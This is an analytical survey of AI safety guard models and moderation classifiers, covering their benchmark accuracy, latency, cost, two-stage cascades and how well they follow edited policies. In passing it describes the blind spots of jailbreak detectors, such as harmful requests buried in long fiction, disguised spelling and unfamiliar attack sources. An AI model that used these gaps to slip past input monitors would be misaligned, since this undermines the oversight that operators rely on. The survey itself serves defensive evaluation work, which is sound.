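GLiGuard scores within 1.7 points of the best guard model on prompts. Two of the five prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On the other three sets, GLiGuard ties with WildGuard and trails the best model, NemoGuard, by 2.6 points.

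Fastino Labs wrote the paper about its own model, GLiGuard, and slightly favored it by choosing its decision rule on the test sets themselves. The rule gives a final verdict of "unsafe" if either the safety task or the harm categories indicate a problem, and Fastino Labs chose it because it had the highest average. The safety task alone averaged 87.0.

The results on replies are less convincing. GLiGuard's average of 82.7 depends on SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and the next best model scored 70.5. Without SafeRLHF, its average is more than six points below those of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. None of the 16 guard models that Liu and colleagues tested on SafeRLHF scored above 72.5, so the GLiGuard test may have used a different sample of the dataset. GLiGuard's lowest score was 74.3 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous, while WildGuard scored 94.7.

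The comparison with WildGuard best shows the effect of model size, because both models were trained on the same dataset. The larger model, more than 20 times the size of the other, scored almost no higher on prompts but probably several points higher on replies.

The developers also examined GLiGuard's mistakes on prompts. It flagged a question about asking someone out on a date as sexual content, and it missed harmful requests embedded in long fictional stories. Some apparent mistakes were due to doubtful labels. One test set labels a request for a hit man as safe, and another labels "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe, apparently because of the conversation around it. Such labels affect every model's score, so they aren't evidence that GLiGuard deserves a higher ranking.

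### What fine-tuning and size each add

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a similar family of encoders from a different team. The team sometimes calls them GLiGuard too, but they are separate from the other GLiGuard. The compact versions have about 146 million parameters and the larger one, Omni, has 209 million. All versions can also detect personal data. The table gives average F1 on five tests of prompts and replies, two of them multilingual.

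| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | F1 on multilingual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 79.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 80.9 | 66.1 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 76.9 | 58.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 75.3 | 66.3 |
| GLiNER Guard, best compact version | 145 million | 74.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 69.7 | 54.7 |
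| GLiNER2 Multi | 209 million | 66.6 | 29.9 |

Omni was built from GLiNER2 Multi, a general-purpose encoder of the same size, so the 10-point difference between them measures how much safety training adds. Fine-tuning also improved the much larger gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's tests.

Omni trails the best guard model by almost ten points, mostly because of the multilingual tests. On English prompts from Aegis 2.0, it trails WildGuard by less than two points. The training data differed between models, so size explains only part of the gap. The encoders were also trained on at most 384 tokens at a time, which may make them less accurate on long replies.

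In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes on the same training data. They tuned DeBERTa and Gemma 2B, a generative model more than ten times as large, to detect jailbreaks. They also trained much simpler classifiers that run on ordinary processors and use the frequencies of words and letter sequences. These included a support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a weight for each feature, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

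| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | Jailbreaks caught, new sources | Harmless prompts flagged, new sources | F1, disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 27% | about 7% | 0.910 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 26% | about 4% | 0.948 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 48% | about 19% | 0.684 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.974 | 67% | about 22% | 0.687 |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.960 | 98% | about 42% | 0.927 |

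On prompts from familiar sources, a word-counting classifier did as well as DeBERTa and almost as well as Gemma. On new sources, Gemma caught 19 percentage points more of the jailbreaks than DeBERTa, with a similar rate of false alarms, so a larger model seems to help more with unfamiliar text. The false alarm rates were calculated from the published precision and recall, and they are rough because the test had only 100 harmless prompts.

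Mamba, a small network that reads text from left to right, had an F1 of 0.981 on the new sources. Majhi and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands the intent of an attack, but 97% of the prompts from those sources were jailbreaks, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. The same trained version of Mamba produced the scores on both familiar and new sources, so it may have seen prompts from the "new" sources in training.

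The results on disguised spelling, such as "4" for "a", may also be unfair to DeBERTa and Gemma. The paper lists a separate LightGBM threshold for these texts, which suggests that LightGBM was trained on disguised examples.

On hate speech, F1 was 0.872 for LightGBM, 0.889 for DeBERTa and 0.915 for Gemma. An operator with half a million labelled texts, as Majhi and colleagues had, can thus get fairly accurate results from word counts.

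### Why speed measurements disagree

Published speeds for the same guard model can differ by a factor of ten. Jeon and colleagues measured 718 to 917 milliseconds (ms) per text for Llama Guard 4 and less than 20 ms for their encoders, which also scored higher than both Llama Guard models. Liu and colleagues report 62 ms for Llama Guard 4 and 64 ms for the largest Qwen3Guard, which took 423 to 486 ms in the GLiGuard test. The published figures for WildGuard are 74, 418 and 744 ms.

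Batch size explains most of the difference for Qwen3Guard, because chips process several texts at once more efficiently than one at a time. The GLiGuard test timed texts one at a time, while Liu and colleagues measured the time per text in batches of eight. In batches of eight, the GLiGuard test processed about 14 texts a second, or 71 ms each, which is close to the 64 ms that Liu and colleagues measured. The time per text in a batch determines the cost, but a user has to wait for the whole batch, which takes more than half a second.

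Batch size doesn't explain the difference for Llama Guard 4, because Jeon and colleagues also measured 718 ms per text in batches of eight. They used Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017. Liu and colleagues don't name the chip they used for their speed tests, but a newer chip could be several times faster than a V100.

Software probably accounts for much of the rest. To write a token, a chip must read all the model's weights from memory. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights of two bytes each, or 24 gigabytes, and a V100 reads about 900 gigabytes a second, so a token takes at least 27 ms. A verdict of 3.4 tokens would take about 90 ms, plus the time to process the policy and the conversation, which is far less than 917 ms. The software also apparently made little use of batching for the guard model, since batches of eight raised Llama Guard 4's output only from 1.1 to 1.3 texts a second,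 while the smaller encoder's output rose from 63 to 245.

Overhead also seems to have affected the GLiGuard test, where the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took as long as the 8-billion-parameter one, although it does half the computation. The developers ran the guard models with a general-purpose library, and software built for serving language models would probably have been faster.

Ratios are more reliable when both models ran in the same test:

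| Test | Encoder | Guard model | Encoder's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minko and colleagues, one text | GLiNER Guard, 20 ms | YuFeng-XGuard, 51 ms | 2.6 times |
| *GLiGuard*, one text | GLiGuard, 26–73 ms | ShieldGemma 27B, 85–314 ms | 3 to 4 times |
| *GLiGuard*, one text | GLiGuard, 26–73 ms | Qwen3Guard 8B, 426–486 ms | 7 to 17 times |
| Minko and colleagues, one text | GLiNER Guard, 20 ms | WildGuard, 744 ms | 37 times |
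| Jeon and colleagues, one text | Ettin 150M, 16 ms | Llama Guard 4, 917 ms | 58 times |
| Jeon and colleagues, batches of eight | Ettin 150M, 245 a second | Llama Guard 4, 1.3 a second | 187 times |

In this comparison, the length of a guard model's output affects its speed more than the model's size does. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, was faster than the much smaller Qwen3Guard because it generates a single token. YuFeng-XGuard also generates its verdict in about one token.

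For a single message, an encoder is about three times as fast as a guard model that answers in one token, and often ten or more times as fast as one that writes several labels. In batches of eight or more, GLiGuard processed 11 to 15 times as many texts a second as ShieldGemma or the largest Qwen3Guard, so about ten times is a reasonable estimate of the throughput advantage. The 187-fold advantage depends on the V100 test and shouldn't be applied to other systems.

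A fast encoder can also respond slowly when the server is busy. Under heavy load, GLiNER Guard processed 194 requests a second, but the median request took 480 ms because requests had to queue.

### The cost of a million messages a day

Majhi and colleagues estimated costs from Amazon's cloud prices in December 2025. If a machine costs $h$ dollars an hour and processes one text in $t$ milliseconds, a million texts cost

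$$\frac{h\,t}{3.6}$$

dollars. DeBERTa took 27.5 ms on a machine that costs $1.006 an hour, for a total of $7.68. The other estimates were $0.17 for the SVM, $2.77 for LightGBM and $13.54 for Gemma 2B. These figures are approximate because Majhi and colleagues timed the models on more powerful machines than the ones they priced. They also assume that the machine is always busy. DeBERTa would finish a million messages in under eight hours, and an operator who rents the machine all day pays about $24.

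The cost of a guard model depends on which speed measurement is right. Jeon and colleagues' eight-chip machine costs $22.03 an hour. At 1.31 texts a second, processing a million texts with Llama Guard 4 would cost about $4,700. At 62 ms per text and the same hourly price, it would cost about $380.

Prompting a commercial model is easier to price. A mid-2026 paper by Jeon and colleagues lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, a million messages would cost $500 for input and $25 for output if each request had 500 tokens of policy and conversation and the model answered in five tokens.

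An operator can also have an encoder examine every message and pass only a share $s$ to the large model. If the encoder costs $c_1$ per message and the large model $c_2$, the average cost per message is

$$c_1 + s\,c_2$$

The table gives the daily cost for a million messages, with DeBERTa as the encoder. DeBERTa alone costs about $8.

| Large model | Large model only | Encoder passes 10% | Encoder passes 40% |
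|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | $14 | $9 | $13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $78 | $15 | $39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $525 | $60 | $218 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1,575 | $165 | $638 |

Two stages cost less than the large model alone if the share of messages the encoder passes on, $s$, is less than $1 - c_1/c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per message of the encoder and the large model. This limit is 98% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Gemma 2B it is 43%, and the saving is at most a few dollars a day.

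### What a second stage can and cannot correct

Suppose the encoder passes every message it flags to the large model, which makes the final decision. If the two models' errors are independent, the whole system has a recall of $r_1 r_2$ and a false positive rate of $f_1 f_2$, where $r_1$ and $f_1$ are the encoder's recall and false positive rate, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ are the large model's. The next table gives results for a hypothetical million messages, of which 10,000 are unsafe. The encoder has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The large model, priced here as Claude Haiku 4.5, has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02.

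| Set-up | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 9,500 | 99,000 | 9% | $8 |
| Large model only | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | $525 |
| Both in sequence | 8,550 | 1,980 | 81% | $65 |

The two-stage system flags far fewer safe messages than either model alone, at about an eighth of the large model's cost. It also misses more unsafe messages. The encoder misses 500, which the large model cannot catch because it never receives them. In practice, the two models' errors are probably not independent. The large model is more likely to flag a safe message if the encoder has wrongly flagged it, so there would be more than 1,980 false alarms.

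Majhi and colleagues built a different two-stage system, in which LightGBM decides the clear cases and passes only those scoring between 0.35 and 0.65 to a second model, Mamba. On jailbreaks from new sources, LightGBM caught 28% and the two stages together caught 40%, although Mamba alone caught 98%. LightGBM scored most of the missed jailbreaks below 0.35, so they never reached Mamba. Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of all the jailbreaks were missed this way, but that figure includes 397 that Mamba received and caught. The true share is at most 60%.

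False alarms can become final in the same way. When Majhi and colleagues also put a keyword filter in front of LightGBM, F1 on familiar sources fell from 0.968 to 0.909, probably in part because the filter blocked harmless prompts that no later stage could review.

Minko and colleagues used a compact GLiNER Guard encoder as the first stage and YuFeng-XGuard as the second. Each time in the last column of the table is the encoder's 20 ms plus YuFeng-XGuard's 51 ms multiplied by the share in that row.

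| Share of prompts passed on | F1 on multilingual prompts | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 20 ms |
| 43% | 77.4 | 42 ms |
| 62% | 81.1 | 52 ms |
| All, without the encoder | 85.8 | 51 ms |

The encoder passes on 62% of prompts, so the two stages together take as much time as YuFeng-XGuard alone, and they score almost five points lower. The encoder would save more time if the server processed texts in large batches, because its speed advantage is greater there. Still, adding a first stage makes little sense when the second is already fast and the first stage's predictions are often uncertain.

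To estimate how many unsafe messages the first stage misses, an operator can send a random sample of unflagged messages to the large model. In the example with a million messages, a sample of 10,000 would cost about $5 to check and contain five or six of the 500 missed messages. A single day's sample gives only a rough estimate, but a month of daily samples would contain about 170 missed messages.

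## Tests with written and changing rules

An encoder stays inexpensive only while the service keeps the policy used to label the encoder's training data. But services revise their policies, and the main argument for prompting is that an operator can change a rule by editing the prompt.

### The argument from flexibility

OpenAI made this argument in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents two open-weight models that reason from a policy supplied with each request. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

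1. Services need different policies, and each policy changes over time.
2. A trained classifier never reads the policy. It infers the policy from labelled examples, so a new policy calls for new labels and new training.
3. Labelling and retraining are slow and expensive.
4. A prompted model reads the policy along with each text, so an operator can change the policy by editing the prompt.
5. When the policy changes, the model's verdicts change on the right texts and stay the same on the others.

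The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is evidence from Meta for the third. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that policy writers at Meta first label a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers then train for about two months before producing a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

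The last premise is the least certain. *SingGuard* (2026) points out that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will adapt to it. The model may still apply the idea of harm it learned in training.

### Two services with different rules

Suppose a company runs two chat services. The adult service allows romance but forbids explicit sexual scenes, and the teen service forbids both. Of every 1,000 replies, 40 are explicit, 60 are romantic but not explicit, and 900 are neither. The two policies differ only on the 60 romantic replies.

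A prompted model needs two prompts, one for the adult service and one for the teenage service, that differ by a few sentences, including a definition of romance. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers such prompts, with one policy for graphic sexual content and another for romantic or violent roleplay. The adult service could use the first policy, and the teenage service could use both. The company would still need some labelled replies to test each prompt.

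An encoder trained for the adult service has learned to classify romantic replies as safe. Lowering its threshold for teenagers would work only if romantic replies scored higher than harmless ones, such as answers to medical questions. Otherwise, people have to search the replies already labelled safe for romantic examples. One in 16 of those replies is romantic, so collecting 500 examples means reading about 8,000 replies.

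The company could avoid this by having annotators sort replies into explicit, romantic and neither from the start. A single encoder with these three labels could then work for both services. The adult service would block explicit replies, and the teenage service would block both explicit and romantic ones. But a later rule that permitted kissing and forbade possessive partners would again require new labels.

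Accuracy over all texts is a poor measure of whether a detector has followed a change of policy. A detector that flagged every explicit reply and nothing else on both services would be 100% accurate for adults and 94% accurate for teenagers, even though it missed every romantic reply on the teenagers' service. A good test therefore measures accuracy on the texts that one policy allows and the other prohibits.

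### Whether verdicts follow the criterion

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models judge the same texts under three criteria, one at a time. The appearance criterion covers offensive wording, the intention criterion covers an author's harmful aims, and the demonstration criterion covers methods or details that a reader could copy. A user who asks how to kill someone and get away with it breaks the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because the question contains no instructions.

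GPT-4.1 scored every text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels for each criterion. For example, a text breaks the demonstration criterion if it scores above 3 for a harmful theme and above 4 for either procedural steps or vivid detail. Five people also labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the formula's label on 82% of these texts for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

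The table covers texts that should get different verdicts under the intention and demonstration criteria. It gives the share of these texts for which a model got both verdicts right.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

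Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always gave the same verdict under both criteria would score 0%. On ToxicChat's original labels, the same models were 90% to 94% accurate. They did respond to some changes of criterion. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right on 74% of the texts where the appearance and intention criteria required different verdicts.

ToxicChat, the only one of the four datasets that consists of chatbot conversations, has the worst results, but its new labels look doubtful. Under the intention criterion, Gemini's accuracy was 55% and its recall 16%. ToxicChat's annotators called 7% of the messages toxic. If the same share showed harmful intent, Gemini would have flagged 42% of the harmless messages and 16% of the harmful ones, which is worse than chance. Gemini could have done as well as chance only if the formula marked more than 40% of the messages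 as harmful in intent. The results on the other three datasets are more credible, and they still show that models confuse intent to cause harm with explanations of how to cause it.

The adult and teenage policies may be easier to tell apart because they differ in how far a scene may go, not in the kind of evidence that counts. The criteria were also short, and Zhang, Peng and Loftin acknowledge that clearer instructions might help.

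Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, edited the policy. They took texts that broke a rule on a list, then deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B answered "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first. Some of the 64% may reflect a general tendency to answer "safe", because Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9 with the full policy. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model built for user-written policies, switched to "safe" only 36% of the time. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing model, but any operator could easily repeat the deletion test.

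Permissive rules may be especially hard to follow, which would matter for the adult service. Dong and colleagues applied four sets of rules to 2,000 online comments and posts, none of them chatbot dialogue. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under rules for shopping reviews, which forbid all insults, and 0.51 under rules for esports chat, which forbid only insults about gender and a few kinds of hate and discrimination. Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training overrode the more permissive rules. But fewer texts break the esports rules, which must account for some of the drop. Adding two labelled examples to the prompt raised average F1 across six models by 0.03.

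### Long policies with exceptions

Real policies contain many rules, and some rules modify others. A service might forbid romantic roleplay but permit it when a student is rehearsing a school play. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies to 1,000 simulated chatbot conversations from ten domains, including sexual content. Each conversation comes with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third has about 33 rules written in invented terms, so a model has to learn the concepts from the policy. A model scores only if it names exactly the rules the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

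| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

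These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules. If a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's first two scores are close to these figures, so the drop between them may come mostly from the larger number of rules. Its score on invented terms corresponds to about 94% accuracy per rule. Grok 4.3's score fell more than the extra rules would explain, so it probably had trouble with the exceptions themselves.

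Label errors also limit the scores. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and labeled which rules each conversation broke. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the samples they checked. If only 2% of the labels for individual rules were wrong, a perfect detector would score 72% on the first kind of policy and 56% on the second. The scores leave out refusals, which made up 7.9% of GPT-5.5's answers.

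The most useful result for an operator is that asking about one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. The researchers supplied each rule together with the exceptions and conditions that affect it, so the model no longer had to find them. This method is more expensive, because a policy with 29 rules needs 29 requests per conversation. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 on the two harder kinds of policy but made little difference with independent rules.

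### Models trained to read a policy

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models for this task and recommends them for harms that change quickly, for nuanced subjects, and for services with too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI's technical report compares them with its internal Safety Reasoner and with general-purpose models. The first column of scores gives the share of texts that a model classified correctly under every policy in the prompt.

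| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the open models' scores by 12 to 14 points in the first column, but by only about 3 to 4 points on the public datasets. The models may have partly learned OpenAI's own policies rather than a general ability to read rules. The first column also exaggerates differences between models, because a single wrong verdict makes the whole text count as wrong.

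OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It gives no figures, but the ToxicChat scores are consistent with this. LR-Guard, a large model trained on ToxicChat's labels, scored about four points higher than gpt-oss-safeguard did with a short handwritten policy as its prompt. DeBERTa, a small encoder trained on the same labels, scored about three points lower than gpt-oss-safeguard.

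For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to select texts in the relevant domain, and Safety Reasoner then reviews them against a policy. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

A much smaller model can also learn to apply a written policy. For *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on examples that pair the same text with conflicting policies. A subtle slight, for example, might be unsafe under one hate speech policy but safe under another that forbids only violent threats against certain groups, so a model that ignores the policy must get one of the two labels wrong. The researchers wrote policies of five degrees of strictness for each of seven kinds of harm. To check that a policy was clear, they had a language model paraphrase it, labelled texts under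 both wordings with a tool based on GPT-4, and reviewed the disagreements. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

CoPE's F1 on sexual content was 89, compared with 82 for GPT-4o and 85 for ShieldGemma. On harassment it was 73, compared with 30 for GPT-4o. The researchers held back some texts and policies for these tests, but the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84. CoPE's training left out policies that require judging the author's intentions, which the models tested by Zhang, Peng and Loftin had trouble with. CoPE judges single pieces of online content, so these results may not carry over to dialogue.

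### Reinforcement learning with few labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues trained policy-reading models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it answers to copy. The prompt contains the policy and the content. The model writes several answers, each with its reasoning, and answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

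$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If three of four answers are right and earn 1, and the wrong one earns 0, the right answers get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the example.

This may explain why a few examples were enough. On one of three internal Meta tasks, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each of 677 examples six times. Training on the 61 examples with conflicting answers gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 and 0.79 for the examples the model always got right. Finding conflicting answers requires no labels, so an operator could find them first and pay experts to label only those examples. Across the three tasks, reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples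 often matched ordinary fine-tuning with tens of thousands.

Rewarding only the final verdict shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became empty. The researchers added rewards for format, length and sound reasoning, and had a language model or people judge the reasoning. The Qwen model's F1 on the same task rose from 0.49 to 0.61, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

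The scores clustered near 0 and 1, as with other detectors that reason before the verdict. On another task, the model caught only 5% of violations at 90% precision, but it caught 59% when it gave a first verdict, answered specific questions about the content and then gave a final verdict.

The tasks concern social media accounts and their content, not chatbot dialogue. Each model was trained and tested on the same task, so the experiments don't show whether it would follow an edited policy. Reinforcement learning on a single policy could produce a model that is as likely as an encoder to keep applying that policy after it changes.

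### Written rules and past decisions

An operator can show a model past decisions as well as rules. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) measured the effect of each on Jev and Laya. These models read written instructions, as a language model does, but return a choice, probability or score instead of writing text. All five benchmarks consist of social media content, not dialogue.

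Two benchmarks include written rules. PluRule contains Reddit comments, half of which break a rule of their community, and HateModerate applies Facebook's 41 hate speech policies. A model has to name the broken rule or say that no rule was broken. The precedents are the five most similar past cases with their outcomes. In the last two columns, the model could choose only among rules that appeared in those cases, which makes the task easier.

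| Benchmark and model | All rules | All rules and precedents | Precedents, shortlist | Precedents and rules, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six communities, Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| PluRule, six communities, Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| PluRule, test set, Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PluRule, test set, Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| HateModerate, Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 50.8% |
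| HateModerate, Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

Precedents changed Jev's score by 5 to 22 points and Laya's by −1 to 9 (first two columns). When the model already had precedents, adding the written rules changed its score by no more than about two points in either direction (last two columns). The precedents included the names of the rules, but these did not cause the improvement, since Jev scored slightly higher on HateModerate, at 52.5%, when arbitrary codes replaced the names.

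Jev thus gained more from similar cases than from the text of the rules, which is a problem when the rules change. If the teenage service started with the adult service's past decisions, the five cases most similar to a romantic reply would probably all be marked as allowed. The company would first have to correct those decisions, which again requires labelling.

Precedents also helped Jev when there were no written rules, raising its AUROC on Bluesky posts from 0.89 to 0.94. Laya's AUROC on a set of tweets fell from 0.80 to 0.70 with precedents. On those tweets, Jev without precedents had an F1 of 66.1, about the same as the 65.7 for the best version of Detoxify, a trained classifier. Detoxify was more accurate, at 81.0% against Jev's 74.4%.

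### Retraining for a new rule

Defenders of classifiers can argue that retraining no longer takes months. Soft prompts worked well with 80 labelled examples in most of the dialogue tests, and reinforcement learning needed a few hundred at most. But both methods tune a large model, and an encoder usually needs more examples.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) removes the need for people to label training data. The method starts from a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. A language model writes borderline cases, some that break the rule and some that don't. A second model generates an argument for the intended label, and a panel of judge models must accept that label unanimously. Otherwise, the first model rewrites the case or the system discards it. A small model then trains on the accepted cases.

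Two of the rules concern customer service dialogues. One requires a set reply when a user repeats a message three times, and the other forbids revealing employees' GPS locations. The table gives accuracy on human-labelled conversations.

| Model | Repeated messages | Employee locations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned | 96% | 87% |
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | 92% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 94% | 87% |
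| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, prompted | 89% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, prompted | 52% | 70% |

Fine-tuning brought a very small model up to the level of the best prompted one. Its two-point lead over GPT-5 mini amounts to about three of 158 conversations, so it isn't meaningful. Mazza and Levi work for the company Plurai. Their tuned models are generative, not encoders, and each handles a single rule, so a policy with dozens of interacting rules would be a harder test.

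Some encoders no longer have fixed labels. GLiGuard takes label descriptions as part of its input, so the company could try adding a "romantic roleplay" label for teenagers without retraining. None of the experiments above included such an encoder, and a description of a few words leaves less room for exceptions than a full policy.

Generating the training data automatically still requires a model that can interpret the rule. In Mazza and Levi's method, language models determine which cases break the rule, so the small classifier could learn any errors they make in distinguishing harmful intent from harmful instructions.

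## Detectors applied to real conversation logs

Researchers chose or wrote most of the texts in the tests so far. In logs of ordinary conversations, unsafe content appears at its natural rate and in users' own words. But few of these logs have labels, so a study can usually report how often a detector flags a text but not how often it is right.

### Two detectors on the same conversations

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a sharing link. They ran two detectors on the messages: Detoxify, an encoder trained on online comments, and OpenAI's moderation tool. Because Detoxify supports only some languages, they kept about 73% of the messages. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) had run the same detectors on about a million conversations from a free chatbot service that they built on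 OpenAI's models. The table gives the share of messages, or turns, that each detector flagged.

| Source | Conversations | User turns, Detoxify | User turns, OpenAI | Chatbot turns, Detoxify | Chatbot turns, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 5.2% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
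| Claude | 946 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| All of ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 8.1% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 5.2% |

Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's tool on every platform, and fewer chatbot turns on every platform except Claude. WildChat shows the same pattern. Yan and colleagues suggest that the two detectors are calibrated to different styles of writing. Detoxify was trained mainly on rude comments, and users swear more than chatbots do. A chatbot's sexual scene may contain no rude words, which would explain why OpenAI's tool, with its separate category for sexual content, flags more chatbot turns.

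The size of the gap also depends on the threshold used for Detoxify. Both teams flagged any message that scored above 0.1, which is low, and a higher threshold would have reduced all of Detoxify's rates. The table therefore can't show which detector is inherently stricter.

The high rate at which Detoxify flagged Claude's turns comes from a small sample and apparently from a few long conversations. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies, but only 4.8% of the conversations contained a flagged reply, so the conversations with flagged replies must have been longer than average.

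Detectors with similar flagging rates can also disagree about individual messages. Yan and colleagues report only the rates, but Zhao and colleagues also report the overlap between detectors. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. These figures correspond to a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.53 for chatbot turns.

Zhao and colleagues checked by hand some of the messages that only one detector had flagged, and found that most were toxic. This small amount of human labelling provides some evidence about recall. If every flag was right, OpenAI's tool missed 42% of the toxic user turns that at least one detector found. If only half of the single-detector flags were right, it missed 31%. Neither figure includes toxic messages that both detectors missed.

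Toxic messages and toxic replies tend to occur together. Yan and colleagues compared the average toxicity scores of the user's and the chatbot's turns in each conversation. On each of the five platforms, the rank correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. They conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies, but the same correlation would appear if chatbots steered roleplays towards sex, or if a subject such as sexual health raised the detector's scores on both sides.

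### Explicit requests and explicit replies

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) prompted OpenAI's o4-mini to look for sexually explicit content in the 573,453 English conversations of WildChat. To save money, they removed conversations that contained words typical of other uses, such as "python", "cover letter" or "email". They then gave the model the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation, along with definitions of three categories and one worked example. The labelling still cost almost $1,000 and took several days.

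The model labelled 57,724 conversations explicit, or 10% of the total. Most of these were stories or roleplay. Among conversations where users asked for fiction, it labelled 27% explicit.

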